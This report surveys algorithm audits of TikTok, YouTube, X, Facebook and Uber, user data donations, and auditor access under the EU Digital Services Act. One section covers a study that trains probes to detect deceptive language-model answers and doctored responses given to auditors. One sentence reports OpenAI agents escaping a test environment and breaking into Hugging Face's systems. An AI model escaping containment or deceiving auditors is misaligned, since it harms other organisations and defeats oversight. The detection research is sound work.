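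A regulator's question comes from a law, so the audit has to use that law's definitions. The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. Its definition of an advert covers only content that someone pays the platform to promote. If a cosmetics company instead pays an influencer to promote its products in a video, the ban doesn't cover that video.

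*The DSA's Blind Spot* reports an audit of both kinds of advertising on TikTok. The researchers registered pairs of accounts in Germany, one as a minor aged 16 or 17 and the other as an adult aged 20 or 21, with the same gender and interest. A language model checked each video's description against the account's interest, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos and skipped the rest. The accounts ran for an hour a day for ten days in December 2025.

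The four pairs of accounts had interests in beauty, fitness, gaming and politics. The researchers dropped the politics pair because its feeds filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which even people found difficult to label. The other six accounts received 7,095 videos, and a model that analyses images and text classified 1,346 of them as advertising. In a sample of 113 videos, the model's choice of advert type matched human labels about 90% of the time.

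The researchers measured profiling by taking the share of an account's adverts that matched its interest and subtracting the share on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests.

The adult accounts for fitness and gaming received 301 and 208 adverts that TikTok was paid to show, while the matching minor accounts received none and seven. The pattern reversed for beauty, where the minor account received 21 and the adult account six. The adult accounts' adverts matched their interests 10 to 16 percentage points more often than the baseline. The researchers found no consistent profiling of minors and concluded that TikTok complied with the ban.

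That conclusion rests on only 28 adverts. Three of the seven shown to the minor interested in gaming were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other minors. This difference is significant under the study's test, but that test is unreliable for such small numbers. An exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.08. The audit therefore doesn't establish whether TikTok profiles minors for paid adverts, although two of the three minors clearly received far fewer paid adverts than the adults did.

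The evidence on influencer and brand promotions is much stronger. For the minor interested in beauty, 136 of 148 promotions were about beauty, compared with 5 of 89 for the other minors. The equivalent gap for each of the three minors was between 84 and 93 percentage points. Of their 237 promotions, 223 had no commercial label.

The adult accounts had gaps of 60 to 87 points, so this kind of matching wasn't limited to minors. A feed full of make-up videos will also contain make-up promotions, even if the algorithm takes no account of whether a video is commercial. The legal argument is that minors are still shown commercial content that matches their interests and that the ban doesn't cover, whether or not TikTok singles them out. The researchers recommend widening the law's definition of an advert and extending the ban to match.

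### Questions from families in Kyrgyzstan

*Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit prompted by parents in Kyrgyzstan who feared that YouTube was teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. They wanted to know whether YouTube was steering their children away from Kyrgyz, and what they could do about it. The audit built on about eight months of fieldwork with 15 families in Bishkek, the capital. Of 74 videos that the fieldworkers saw children watch, 70 were in Russian. One family had blocked popular Russian bloggers, but the children switched to English.

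The researchers developed the audit's questions in conversation with families and Kyrgyz research assistants. They ran the accounts on computers in Kyrgyzstan. Students at a Bishkek university labelled the languages in 10,741 videos by hand, because no public software could identify spoken Kyrgyz reliably enough.

In the simplest experiment, researchers opened YouTube's homepage as a new user 232 times each in Bishkek and in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. Russian and Kyrgyz videos were about equally common in Bishkek. In Kochkor, Kyrgyz videos weren't clearly more common than Russian ones, so the recommendations didn't reflect the language people spoke there.

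In a second experiment, searches in Kyrgyz mostly returned Kyrgyz videos, and searches in Russian mostly returned Russian ones. But some terms that appeal to children, such as "Minecraft" and "Harry Potter", are spelled the same in both languages, and searches for these returned far more Russian videos than Kyrgyz ones.

The third experiment varied the accounts' behaviour. Each account watched ten videos typical of a child or an adult, in Kyrgyz or Russian, and then took eight browsing steps, choosing at random among the recommendations or returning to the homepage. The accounts never declared an age. The experiment measured what Morosini and colleagues call the response to behaviour, which the parents had asked about.

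Accounts trained on Russian children's videos continued to receive mostly Russian recommendations, and those trained on Kyrgyz adult videos mostly Kyrgyz ones. Accounts trained on Kyrgyz children's videos also began with mostly Kyrgyz recommendations, but by the eighth step, English videos and wordless videos were each more common than Kyrgyz ones. The accounts chose videos at random, which a child who prefers Kyrgyz wouldn't do, so the experiment may exaggerate the drift. Random choice can't be the whole explanation, because the Kyrgyz adult accounts browsed in the same way and didn't drift. Because the drift was towards English and wordless videos, it supports the parents' general fear better than their specific fear about Russian. The search results are stronger evidence for the fear about Russian.

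The researchers then tested a remedy by simulating a shared device. An account watched ten Kyrgyz videos aimed at adults, paused for five minutes and then watched ten children's videos. Kyrgyz recommendations became more common, even when the children's videos were in Russian. Escher and colleagues therefore advise families to share a device instead of giving each child their own. They also suggest translating children's searches into Kyrgyz. Parents can do both without running an audit or waiting for YouTube to change anything.

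The questions didn't transfer easily to other countries. When the team repeated the audit in Algeria, expecting videos in French, YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran. They couldn't interpret this without knowing more about local people's concerns.

### Repeating the TikTok audits

Before the advertising audit, several of the same researchers had tried to repeat older audits of TikTok. Mosnar and colleagues focused on two studies, from 2022 and 2024, that had tested which actions most affect the For You page. The attempt took about nine person-months over five months.

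Part of the difficulty came from the original studies. One study's published code lacked essential parts, including a description of its database, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch each video, and the code did not always match the written description. Mosnar and colleagues also found design mistakes. In some tests, the accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others.

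TikTok had changed as well. One of the original audits had trained accounts on a sports event that was long over. About one video in four was now an advert and one in 20 a livestream, so the software had to handle both. The structure of the web pages differed between countries and changed several times during the work. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to abandon the audit there. One possible cause was that some proxies weren't in the countries their provider claimed.

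The team ran 17 scenarios in January and February 2025. In most of them, a control account and a test account watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, and only the test account liked videos, followed creators, watched some videos for longer or connected from another country.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured personalisation. One measure was popularity, since a more personal feed tends to contain more niche videos. By this measure, likes and follows had an effect, but longer watching did not. When test accounts liked videos or followed creators at random, the average number of views fell by 67% between the first and last 125 videos, compared with 18% for the controls. When test accounts watched random videos for longer, it fell by 2%, compared with 38% for the controls.

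Comparing feeds by shared hashtags gave a different result. Watching had the strongest effect and following creators the second strongest, while random likes made the test and control feeds more alike. Under a strict version of the hashtag measure, feeds in other countries generally had almost nothing in common with the American ones, but under a lenient version, American feeds were 80–90% similar to each other and about 65% similar to most of the foreign ones.

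The original studies had found that following creators mattered most. The reversal in Mosnar and colleagues' results could mean that TikTok changed its algorithm, but they had also changed the hashtags, corrected the watching times and rewritten the software.

European data protection law lets users request the data a company holds about them, so the researchers also requested the records for their automated accounts. The viewing histories almost exactly matched what the accounts had watched, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. TikTok's algorithm may therefore never have received the likes and follows. The missing records don't prove this, because TikTok could have used data that it left out of its reply, but they make the comparison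 between watching and liking unreliable.

One solution is to audit the mobile app, which is also how most people use TikTok. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran the app on simulated phones. They copied an account's viewing history by recording the data the app sent to TikTok and replaying an altered version from new accounts. In a test with cooking videos, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts without a history. An auditor can use this method to give several accounts the same viewing history and then treat each one differently.

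Kaplan and colleagues used the technique to test whether users can remove a topic from their feeds. In one experiment, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not Interested". The button worked significantly better than skipping in ten of 15 later runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In five of the 15 runs, the topic returned in significant amounts when accounts that had used the button started watching it again.

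### What a newsroom or agency would take on

Mosnar and colleagues spent nine person-months reusing someone else's audit, which is a useful guide to the work involved. Members of the team had already audited YouTube with automated accounts, so a newsroom without programmers would probably need more time or outside help. Copying accounts as Kaplan and colleagues did is even harder, because it involves bypassing the app's encryption protections and working out undocumented data formats.

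Running costs depend on the design. The X audit needed a connection located in the right state for every account, a system for recovering locked accounts and a request to GPT-4o for each post. In the TikTok advertising audit, staff had to monitor the accounts continuously. Labelling can be inexpensive. Escher and colleagues paid students nine cents a video and had two students label each one. Labelling the whole set cost roughly $1,900 and took about 180 hours.

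A small organisation could start with the homepage and search experiments from Kyrgyzstan, which don't require trained accounts. A reporter could run a few dozen searches by hand in a fresh browser, although this would reveal only large differences. Anyone who trains accounts can, where the law allows, request the accounts' data afterwards to check that the platform recorded their activity. Running accounts that break a platform's terms still carries legal risk.

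Maintaining the software is a bigger problem for an agency than for a newsroom. A reporter may need it to work for only a few weeks, but an agency that orders a platform to change has to repeat the audit later. Someone must keep repairing the software as the platform's pages change and replacing accounts that the platform bans. The agency should also save every recommended video and its description. Without these records, a later auditor can't tell whether the algorithm changed or people posted different things.

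It is unclear how long a finding stays true. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated some scenarios within a short period, they found no significant differences, but their main conclusions differed from those of a study done more than three years earlier. Publication also takes time, and the X audit came out in July 2026, some 20 months after its accounts stopped running. A journalist can accurately report what a platform showed certain accounts on certain dates, but needs newer evidence to say what it shows people now.

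Automated accounts differ from real users, which limits what these audits can show about the public. The accounts are usually new, often have a single interest and behave more consistently than people do. Morosini and colleagues note that X may weigh profile details differently for new accounts than for established ones, so their results may not hold for established users. An automated account can show that a platform is capable of treating two users differently, but an auditor needs records from real users to find out how many of them have that experience.

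## Records and reports supplied by users

Users can donate records by installing software that saves what they see, by asking a company for the data it holds about them, or by pooling their pay data. They can also describe a problem in public and let others test it.

### A paid panel on Facebook

The Markup, a non-profit American newsroom, ran a panel called Citizen Browser. Its *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) explains that the newsroom paid more than 1,000 people in 48 states to connect a desktop app to their Facebook accounts. One to three times a day, the app opened Facebook and saved the homepage and the suggested groups and pages. Software stripped out names, photos and comments before any journalist saw the records. Building the system took ten months. The newsroom chose the questions and did the analysis, while the panellists only had to sign in and leave the app running.

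Facebook had promised to stop recommending political groups. Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* reports that the panel's data showed such recommendations well after the promise. A small or unrepresentative panel can support a finding like this, because a few real recommendations are enough to contradict the company.

Comparisons between groups of panellists are harder to interpret. The Markup found that very few news stories about the Capitol riot of January 2021 reached both Trump and Biden voters on the panel. But the two groups probably had different friends and followed different pages, so their feeds would have differed even if Facebook had ranked posts the same way for everyone. The Markup acknowledged that it couldn't determine why Facebook showed a particular item.

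The panel also didn't match the population. About 95% of the people approached never completed registration, many because they didn't trust the app. Trump voters made up 28% of the panel but 47% of the electorate, and people who used Facebook only on a phone couldn't take part.

Recording two versions of each person's feed removes some of the uncertainty about what the ranking algorithm causes. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used data that another team had collected from 806 Americans on Twitter in February 2023. The data included each person's feed as ranked by Twitter's algorithm and their feed in time order. Elon Musk's account appeared in the time-ordered feeds of 94 people and the ranked feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts also gained more visibility from the ranking than left-leaning ones, but this advantage disappeared after the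 researchers adjusted for Musk's attention, verification status and how agitating the posts were.

More than three-quarters of the participants leaned left, so for much of the analysis the researchers matched each right-leaning participant with a similar left-leaning one. They call the work a description of what users experienced, not a strict test of cause, because the algorithm had already learned from each user's behaviour.

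### Volunteers who report problems

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gave volunteers a browser extension for reporting any YouTube video they regretted watching (*YouTube Regrets*, 2021). It deliberately left "regret" undefined, so the volunteers decided what counted as a problem. Mozilla set the overall question and did the analysis, with help from research assistants at the University of Exeter.

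The reports covered far more than an auditor would have thought to test, including a sexualised parody of *Toy Story* and a run of far-right channels recommended to someone who mostly watched wilderness survival videos. The assistants judged that, under YouTube's own guidelines, only about 12% of the reported videos should not have been on the site or should not have been recommended, so an audit based on those guidelines would have missed most of what bothered people.

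User reports are weak evidence of how common a problem is. Suppose 10,000 people install a reporting tool and 200 of them experience a particular harm. They feel strongly about it, so 40 of them report it, while 60 of the other 9,800 people report something else. The harm affects 2% of users but accounts for 40% of reports, because the people it affected were about 33 times as likely as other users to send a report.

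If 10,000 volunteers install a reporting tool and 2% of them experience a particular harm, 200 people are affected. If 40 of them report it and the tool collects 100 reports in total, the harm accounts for 40% of reports. With ten times as many volunteers, the tool would collect 1,000 reports, 400 of them about the harm. The 95% interval for the harm's share of reports would narrow from roughly 30–50% to 37–43%, which makes the figure look more reliable but brings it no closer to 2%. Dividing the original 40 reports by all 10,000 installations gives 0.4%, which is too low because 160 affected people didn't report the harm. The auditor could get a better estimate by questioning a random sample of everyone who installed the tool, although this would still leave out people who never installed it.

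Mozilla's figures have the same weakness. Of the 37,380 people who installed the extension, 1,662 sent a report. Mozilla blamed the algorithm partly because 71% of the reports were about videos YouTube had recommended. But YouTube has said that recommendations account for at least 70% of viewing time, so recommended videos might make up about that share of reports even if they were no worse than others.

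Mozilla's better evidence compares reports with the volunteers' total viewing, including that of volunteers who never reported anything. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they had searched for. These rates account for how often people watch each kind of video, but not for the possibility that people are quicker to report a bad video they never asked for. Mozilla accepts that the study can establish what happened to its volunteers but not why.

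### Data that drivers request by law

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein et al., 2025) audited Uber's pay using the same kind of legal data request that the TikTok researchers made for their automated accounts. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested the data on behalf of 258 British drivers, who had made 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Researchers at Oxford analysed the data. They developed their questions over two years of work with the organisation, including a session in which 15 drivers discussed early charts.

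The drivers influenced how the researchers measured pay. Uber counts working time from the moment a driver accepts a job, but an employment tribunal had also counted time spent waiting for one. Before costs such as fuel, drivers earned an average of £29.46 an hour from 2020 to 2024 by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, the figure drivers called "the real line".

Drivers also suspected that Uber was keeping more of each fare. The company used to take a fixed 25%, but in 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. The app didn't show drivers what each passenger had paid, but the requested data did. The average share Uber took per trip was still 25%, as Uber had said, while the median had risen to 29%.

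Uber now kept a larger share of expensive fares, a change that its average share per trip did not show. If Uber keeps 20% of a £10 fare and 30% of a £50 fare, its average share is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the £60 total, or 28%. Binns and colleagues calculated that the amount Uber kept after paying drivers rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour on a trip. Uber calculates its share differently, leaving out passenger discounts and fees such as London's congestion charge.

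The change in how Uber split fares clearly resulted from dynamic pricing, because the split had been fixed before. The effect on pay is less clear. Among 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, and 93 were worse off. But passenger demand and the number of drivers may also have changed, and Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of the pricing. Uber supplied the data from October 2023 onwards, so drivers who had already lost money may have been more likely to join the sample.

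The claim that drivers' pay became less predictable is weaker still. A statistical model trained on trips from 2022 failed badly at predicting pay in 2023, but one trained on trips from 2019 explained 83% of the variation in pay in 2024. If dynamic pricing had made drivers' older experience useless, the 2019 model should have failed too.

Data requests also let the company choose the format of the data. Uber's files had no trip IDs, so the researchers had to match fares to payments by their times. For about a year from February 2022, the fare field no longer recorded what the passenger had paid, which left a gap in the analysis just before dynamic pricing began.

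### Pay records pooled through a union

*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar audit with a drivers' union in Colorado. The union had failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data.

The union and the researchers chose the question together. Members first wanted to investigate misleading bonus offers, but drivers would have had to take screenshots within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. An organiser then suggested measuring Uber's share of the fare. The researchers proposed putting a sign in each car asking passengers to enter what they had paid. Drivers objected that they could lose their accounts if a passenger complained, so the team used Argyle, a service that retrieves pay records once a driver logs in.

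The union recruited 45 drivers, whose records covered 76,625 trips. Uber kept 30% of the fares overall. Before seeing their own results, drivers guessed that Uber kept 55% on average, when the true figure for them was 33%. The pooled records corrected this exaggerated belief, which a collection of anecdotes would probably have reinforced. The 30% figure is somewhat high because the researchers removed trips on which Uber lost money. Binns and colleagues kept such trips, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

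The researchers controlled the full dataset and sent the union slides with charts and explanations. Organisers said they would like to study for themselves how pay changes after states pass new laws.

In June 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring ride-hailing apps to show drivers and passengers how much the passenger paid and how much the driver received. Organisers said the data had helped them negotiate and influenced the bill's language, but Calacci and colleagues couldn't trace any specific wording to the data. Their evidence comes from an interview with two organisers who wanted to keep working with them, so it may be too favourable. The averages were less useful in the campaign than extreme cases, such as trips on which Uber kept 80% or more.

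### Complaints that turn into tests

Users sometimes run the whole investigation. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase for cases in which people notice a harmful behaviour while using a system normally, and then discuss or test it. These users decide what to test, collect the evidence and argue about what it means, whereas in a crowdsourced audit researchers assign the tasks.

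Users can find problems that professionals don't look for. One team spent months removing racial and gender bias from software that writes captions for images. After the release, users pointed out that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

The best-known case began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague whose face Zoom had failed to detect. Twitter's preview cropped out the colleague, and did so again when the user swapped the two sides of the picture and reposted it. Other users then ran similar paired tests, with no researcher organising them. One put Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie explained the result, another user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed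 McConnell.

For *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), Li, Kingsley and colleagues collected 11,323 tweets about the case from 10,160 people, about 94% of whom posted only once. They sorted the tweets by role, using software trained on human-labelled examples. They did the same for 2019 complaints that Apple's credit card gave women lower credit limits than men.

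| Role of the tweet | Twitter cropping | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting emotionally | 69.2% | 0.3% |
| Giving evidence | 9.7% | 3.7% |
| Adding social or technical context | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| Suggesting an explanation or a test | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Spreading news and information | 4.7% | 85.1% |

Only a small minority did anything like testing in either case. Li and colleagues argue that the other tweets mattered because they attracted journalists and pressured companies and officials. Researchers have since built tools to guide users through testing.

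A thread of users' examples can't establish how often a system fails, because people who run a test and see nothing odd have little reason to post it. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, acknowledge users' complaints about the cropping software but note that individual examples can't prove a systematic bias. One user had gone further and run 92 comparisons with a research collection of face photographs, but that was still a small sample. Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, then ran a much larger analysis, found systematic disparities and recommended that Twitter stop using the software to choose crops. Twitter removed it in May 2021.

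Complaints about the Apple Card began when a software entrepreneur reported a credit limit 20 times his wife's, and other couples described similar gaps. New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days and concluded about a year and a half later that there had been no illegal discrimination. The couples' accounts were a good reason to investigate, but only someone with access to the applications could compare men and women with similar finances.

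The publicity a complaint gets is a poor guide to whether it is right. Business owners accused Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that refused to buy adverts, and their complaints led to many lawsuits, all unsuccessful. Guests on Booking.com correctly worked out that its lowest possible score was 2.5 out of 10, but few people noticed. In January 2019, a user pointed out that Twitter's cropping had cut off the heads of two women in a photograph but not those of the two men beside them. Hardly anyone took up the complaint, although the same software caused an outcry the following year.

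### Does contributing data count as uptake?

There is a good case that people who supply records to an audit aren't themselves using an auditing method. Citizen Browser's panellists didn't choose a question, design a test or interpret a result, and they took part in a project that others had arranged. On this view, Mozilla's 37,380 installations show that it recruited successfully, but are little evidence of whether anyone would use the method without Mozilla.

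People who supply records are arguably using the auditing method themselves, because contributing is the part designed for non-specialists and the audit can't happen without it. Some also do more than hand over records. Uber drivers in Colorado, for example, rejected one research design, helped choose another and learned how much of their own fares the company had kept.

The stricter answer is more useful for judging whether a method can outlast its authors, but it should apply to organisations as well as individuals. Worker Info Exchange has helped hundreds of workers request their data, which counts as uptake of data requests even if the workers never analyse the files. The Markup's *Bringing the Citizen Browser Project to Germany* (2021) describes a borderline case, in which journalists at Süddeutsche Zeitung would analyse a German panel's Facebook feeds in partnership with The Markup.

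The Twitter users acted most independently, since nobody recruited them or told them what to test. But most of them improvised rather than applying a method they had read about. Their tests are strong evidence that non-specialists will audit a system when they notice a problem, but much weaker evidence that they will adopt a published method.

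## What access auditors get, and how much it matters

Uber and TikTok both gave auditors incomplete records. Most of the debate about access, however, has been about how far auditors should be able to look inside a system. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that this depends on the question the auditors are asking, and that some audits gain more from extra data than from a closer look inside the system.

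### Five levels of access

- The public interface is what any user sees, such as a search page, a feed or a chat window. The automated accounts on X and TikTok worked at this level.
- A programming interface, or API, lets a program send requests and collect the answers in bulk, which makes large paired tests practical. The company sets the price and the limits. A language model reached this way may also lack the hidden instructions that shape its answers in the company's own app.
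- The operator's records contain past decisions, the information behind them and sometimes what happened afterwards. New York's financial regulator needed such records to settle the Apple Card complaints.
- The code contains the rules a system follows and the order in which it applies them.
- Model internals are the numbers inside a trained model. They include its weights, which are fixed by training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it calculates for each input, one layer after another.

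Deeper access doesn't always replace shallower access. To measure how often a benefits agency's software wrongly accuses women of fraud, an auditor can use the agency's records without seeing the code, which wouldn't be enough on its own.

Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough for a rigorous audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe this disagreement in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and test the question by simulation.

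### Trading access against data

Goyal and colleagues simulated an auditor using a probe, a small neural network that learned from examples with known answers. They varied three resources together: how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could send, and how much compute it had to analyse the model's responses, measured by the size of the probe.

One task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. If *f*(*x*) is the classifier's prediction for a person *x*, and *a* records which group the person belongs to, the fairness gap is:

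gap = |E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 0]|

E stands for the average. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for a large gap and penalising others for one, so that the true gaps varied widely. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these classifiers, then used it to estimate the gaps of 253 others, with 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

With a reasonably large probe, sending more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Enlarging the probe cut it by 2 to 10 points. Giving the probe access to more of the classifier's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

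The gap between two groups is the difference between their average outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mainly needs more of them. Suppose a system approves about half the applicants in each group. With 50 queries per group, the standard error of the measured gap is about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes 5,000 queries per group.

Access mattered much more when the developer cheated. A company that recognises an auditor's queries could return doctored answers. To simulate this, the researchers trained another 1,500 classifiers and had a dishonest developer answer some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to give the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The probe had to tell these manipulated responses from honest ones. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random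 honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

A probe given only yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "yes" alone can't be tied to a particular input. Adding the raw score behind each decision raised the result by 0.08 on average. Adding the last hidden layer, closest to the output, raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input by 0.05. With all of this access, the average was still only about 0.7, though it includes probes that learned from a single query per model.

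The last task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive, and the probe had no access to that instruction. Access to one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With access to one hidden layer, the probe scored 0.92 from 100 example replies, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored from 3,000 replies without that access.

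The probes had mostly learned to recognise one kind of lie. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on that kind but averaged 0.67 on other kinds. When models lied by changing their answer to a multiple-choice question, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, and deeper access made the results slightly worse. More access has helped with some other problems, such as finding an objective that researchers had planted in a language model.

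The simulation by Goyal and colleagues let auditors learn from a thousand similar classifiers with known fairness gaps, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The classifiers also had only five inputs each. The main comparisons used whichever of 64 runs did best on the test data, but a real auditor wouldn't know which run that was. Other methods might get more out of the same resources. The experiments also left out documentation, logs and the freedom to choose each query based on the last answer.

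The finding about fairness gaps is the most likely to hold elsewhere, because it follows largely from how the gap is defined. The figures for lies varied with the model and the type of lie, so they are the least likely to hold elsewhere.

### Counts, samples and synthetic records

Auditors who ask for an operator's records often receive a reduced version. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested which reductions lead to wrong conclusions. Using real data, they trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and another to predict public health insurance coverage among 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. They then compared a full audit of each model for racial disparities with audits that used poorer data.

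The summary figures were tables, one for each racial group, showing how many predictions of each kind were right and wrong. The tables included random noise to protect individuals, a technique called differential privacy. Disparities calculated from them were generally accurate unless the noise was very strong or the sample was small. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only tables of this kind to examine the tax authority's software for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

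Summary tables limit auditors to comparisons someone chose beforehand. If an agency supplies one table by race and another by sex, an auditor can't find out how the system treats Black women. The auditor also can't investigate what caused a disparity. Zaccour and colleagues therefore recommend publishing such tables routinely, but as an addition to individual records.

Individual records are more flexible, but they misled the simulated auditors in several ways:

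- Small samples sometimes reversed the result. When the true gap was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people pointed to the wrong group. With 500 people, 25% did.
- If the auditor had to run the records through the model and an important variable was missing, large disparities looked smaller than they were. Auditors may not notice, because they seldom have a full list of the variables a model uses.
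- Synthetic records, which software generates to resemble real ones, hid disparities. All four generators in the study understated them. One of the four, PrivBayes, suggested equal treatment however unequal the real data were.

Some auditors have records but no access to the model or its decisions, so they have to build a copy. In the simulations, this worked if the auditor had a much larger sample and knew the type of model and its settings.

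Even these poorer audits were easier than most real ones. The auditors always knew each person's race and true outcome, the models made simple yes-or-no predictions, and the researchers created the large disparities by reassigning people's race. Still, the results suggest that if an operator offers a regulator or campaign group synthetic records to protect privacy, real counts by group are probably a better choice, provided that the operator also discloses the sample size and how much noise it added.

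### What X's published code left out

X published much of the code for its For You feed in 2023 and released a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the updated version, which has about 615,000 lines. They worked backwards from the finished feed, tracing each decision to the code and data that produced it. When they reached something missing from the release, they recorded a dead end. They used Anthropic's Claude models to trace references between files and checked the findings themselves.

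They sorted the components into four tiers:

| Tier | What an auditor can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | What the code does, and how strongly | A filter removes posts more than 48 hours old |
| Parameter-dependent | What the code does, but not how strongly | Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow have their score multiplied by 0.75, unless X has changed the number |
| Interface only | That a decision happens, but not how | X's language model, Grok, labels posts as spam |
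| Opaque | A name | An internal table lists "evergreen" posts |

Most of the components that select and rank posts were in the bottom two tiers. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends. The release contained 30 weights that determine how much a predicted like, reply or other reaction adds to a post's score, but all were set to zero because X keeps the real values elsewhere. The release also omitted the models that predict those reactions.

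The code did let outsiders answer some questions. In 2023, if a post's author was a paying subscriber, the code multiplied the post's score by 4 for the author's followers and by 2 for other users. By 2025, these boosts had disappeared or were in code that no longer ran. The author's subscription status was still an input to the main ranking model, but an outsider couldn't tell whether it raised a post's score.

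Grok could also label each post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, the label didn't affect recommendations, and the release was consistent with this. The code could log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user received. This logging was off by default, and the release didn't show whether X had switched it on.

The release also contained parts of the 2023 system that the new feed never used. This old code referred to 36 missing settings, which Bekavac and Mayer would have reported as dead ends if they hadn't first checked which code was in use.

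A code audit can't confirm that the published code is what the company runs. In January 2026, X published a separate, rewritten version of its recommendation code, which this audit did not cover. Even so, the 13 dead ends are useful to a regulator because they identify which items to request. For example, Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking for the scores of matched posts with the author's subscriber status switched on and off, which would be a paired test inside the ranking model.

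### Why operators refuse, and the replies

Operators object to giving access mainly on grounds of privacy, trade secrets and security, and all three concerns have some basis. A platform's records include people who never agreed to take part in research. Competitors could copy ranking weights, and spammers could use published moderation thresholds to avoid detection. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used ordinary API access to extract training data, imitate a model's abilities and get around its safeguards.

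The usual reply to privacy objections is that operators can protect individuals without blocking an audit, as the noisy tables in *Access Denied* show. Critics also question whether platforms apply this objection consistently. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a keynote in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS noted that platforms called their data too sensitive for researchers while selling it to customers.

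Concerns about trade secrets and security can be addressed by giving access to selected auditors under conditions of confidentiality. Zaccour and colleagues point out that financial audits carry similar risks and are nevertheless standard. Restricting access in this way addresses the risk of leaks well, but the terms of access can still limit what the auditors find.

One 2026 inquiry had especially narrow terms. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

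Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over several resources at once. A company that won't reveal its model's internals could offer more queries instead. Their results suggest that an auditor measuring a fairness gap could accept this offer, but one who suspects doctored answers should not.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU has tried to settle part of this dispute by law. The strictest rules in its Digital Services Act apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list of these services in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. They have until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

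Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data, separate from the audits that platforms must commission under Article 37. Researchers apply to the platform for public data, such as posts anyone can read, under Article 40(12). To get non-public data, they apply to a national regulator to become "vetted researchers" under Article 40(4). Both routes are only for research on systemic risks, such as illegal content or harm to elections.

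Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator, lists seven conditions for vetted researchers. They must:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose their funding
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- need the data they request, for the period they request
- study systemic risks in the EU or measures to reduce them
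- publish their results free of charge

An application for non-public data goes through these steps:

1. The researchers check whether public data would be enough.
2. They describe the data they want. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and superficial, so applicants partly have to guess what exists. Each platform needs its own application.
3. They apply through an EU website, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its European base.
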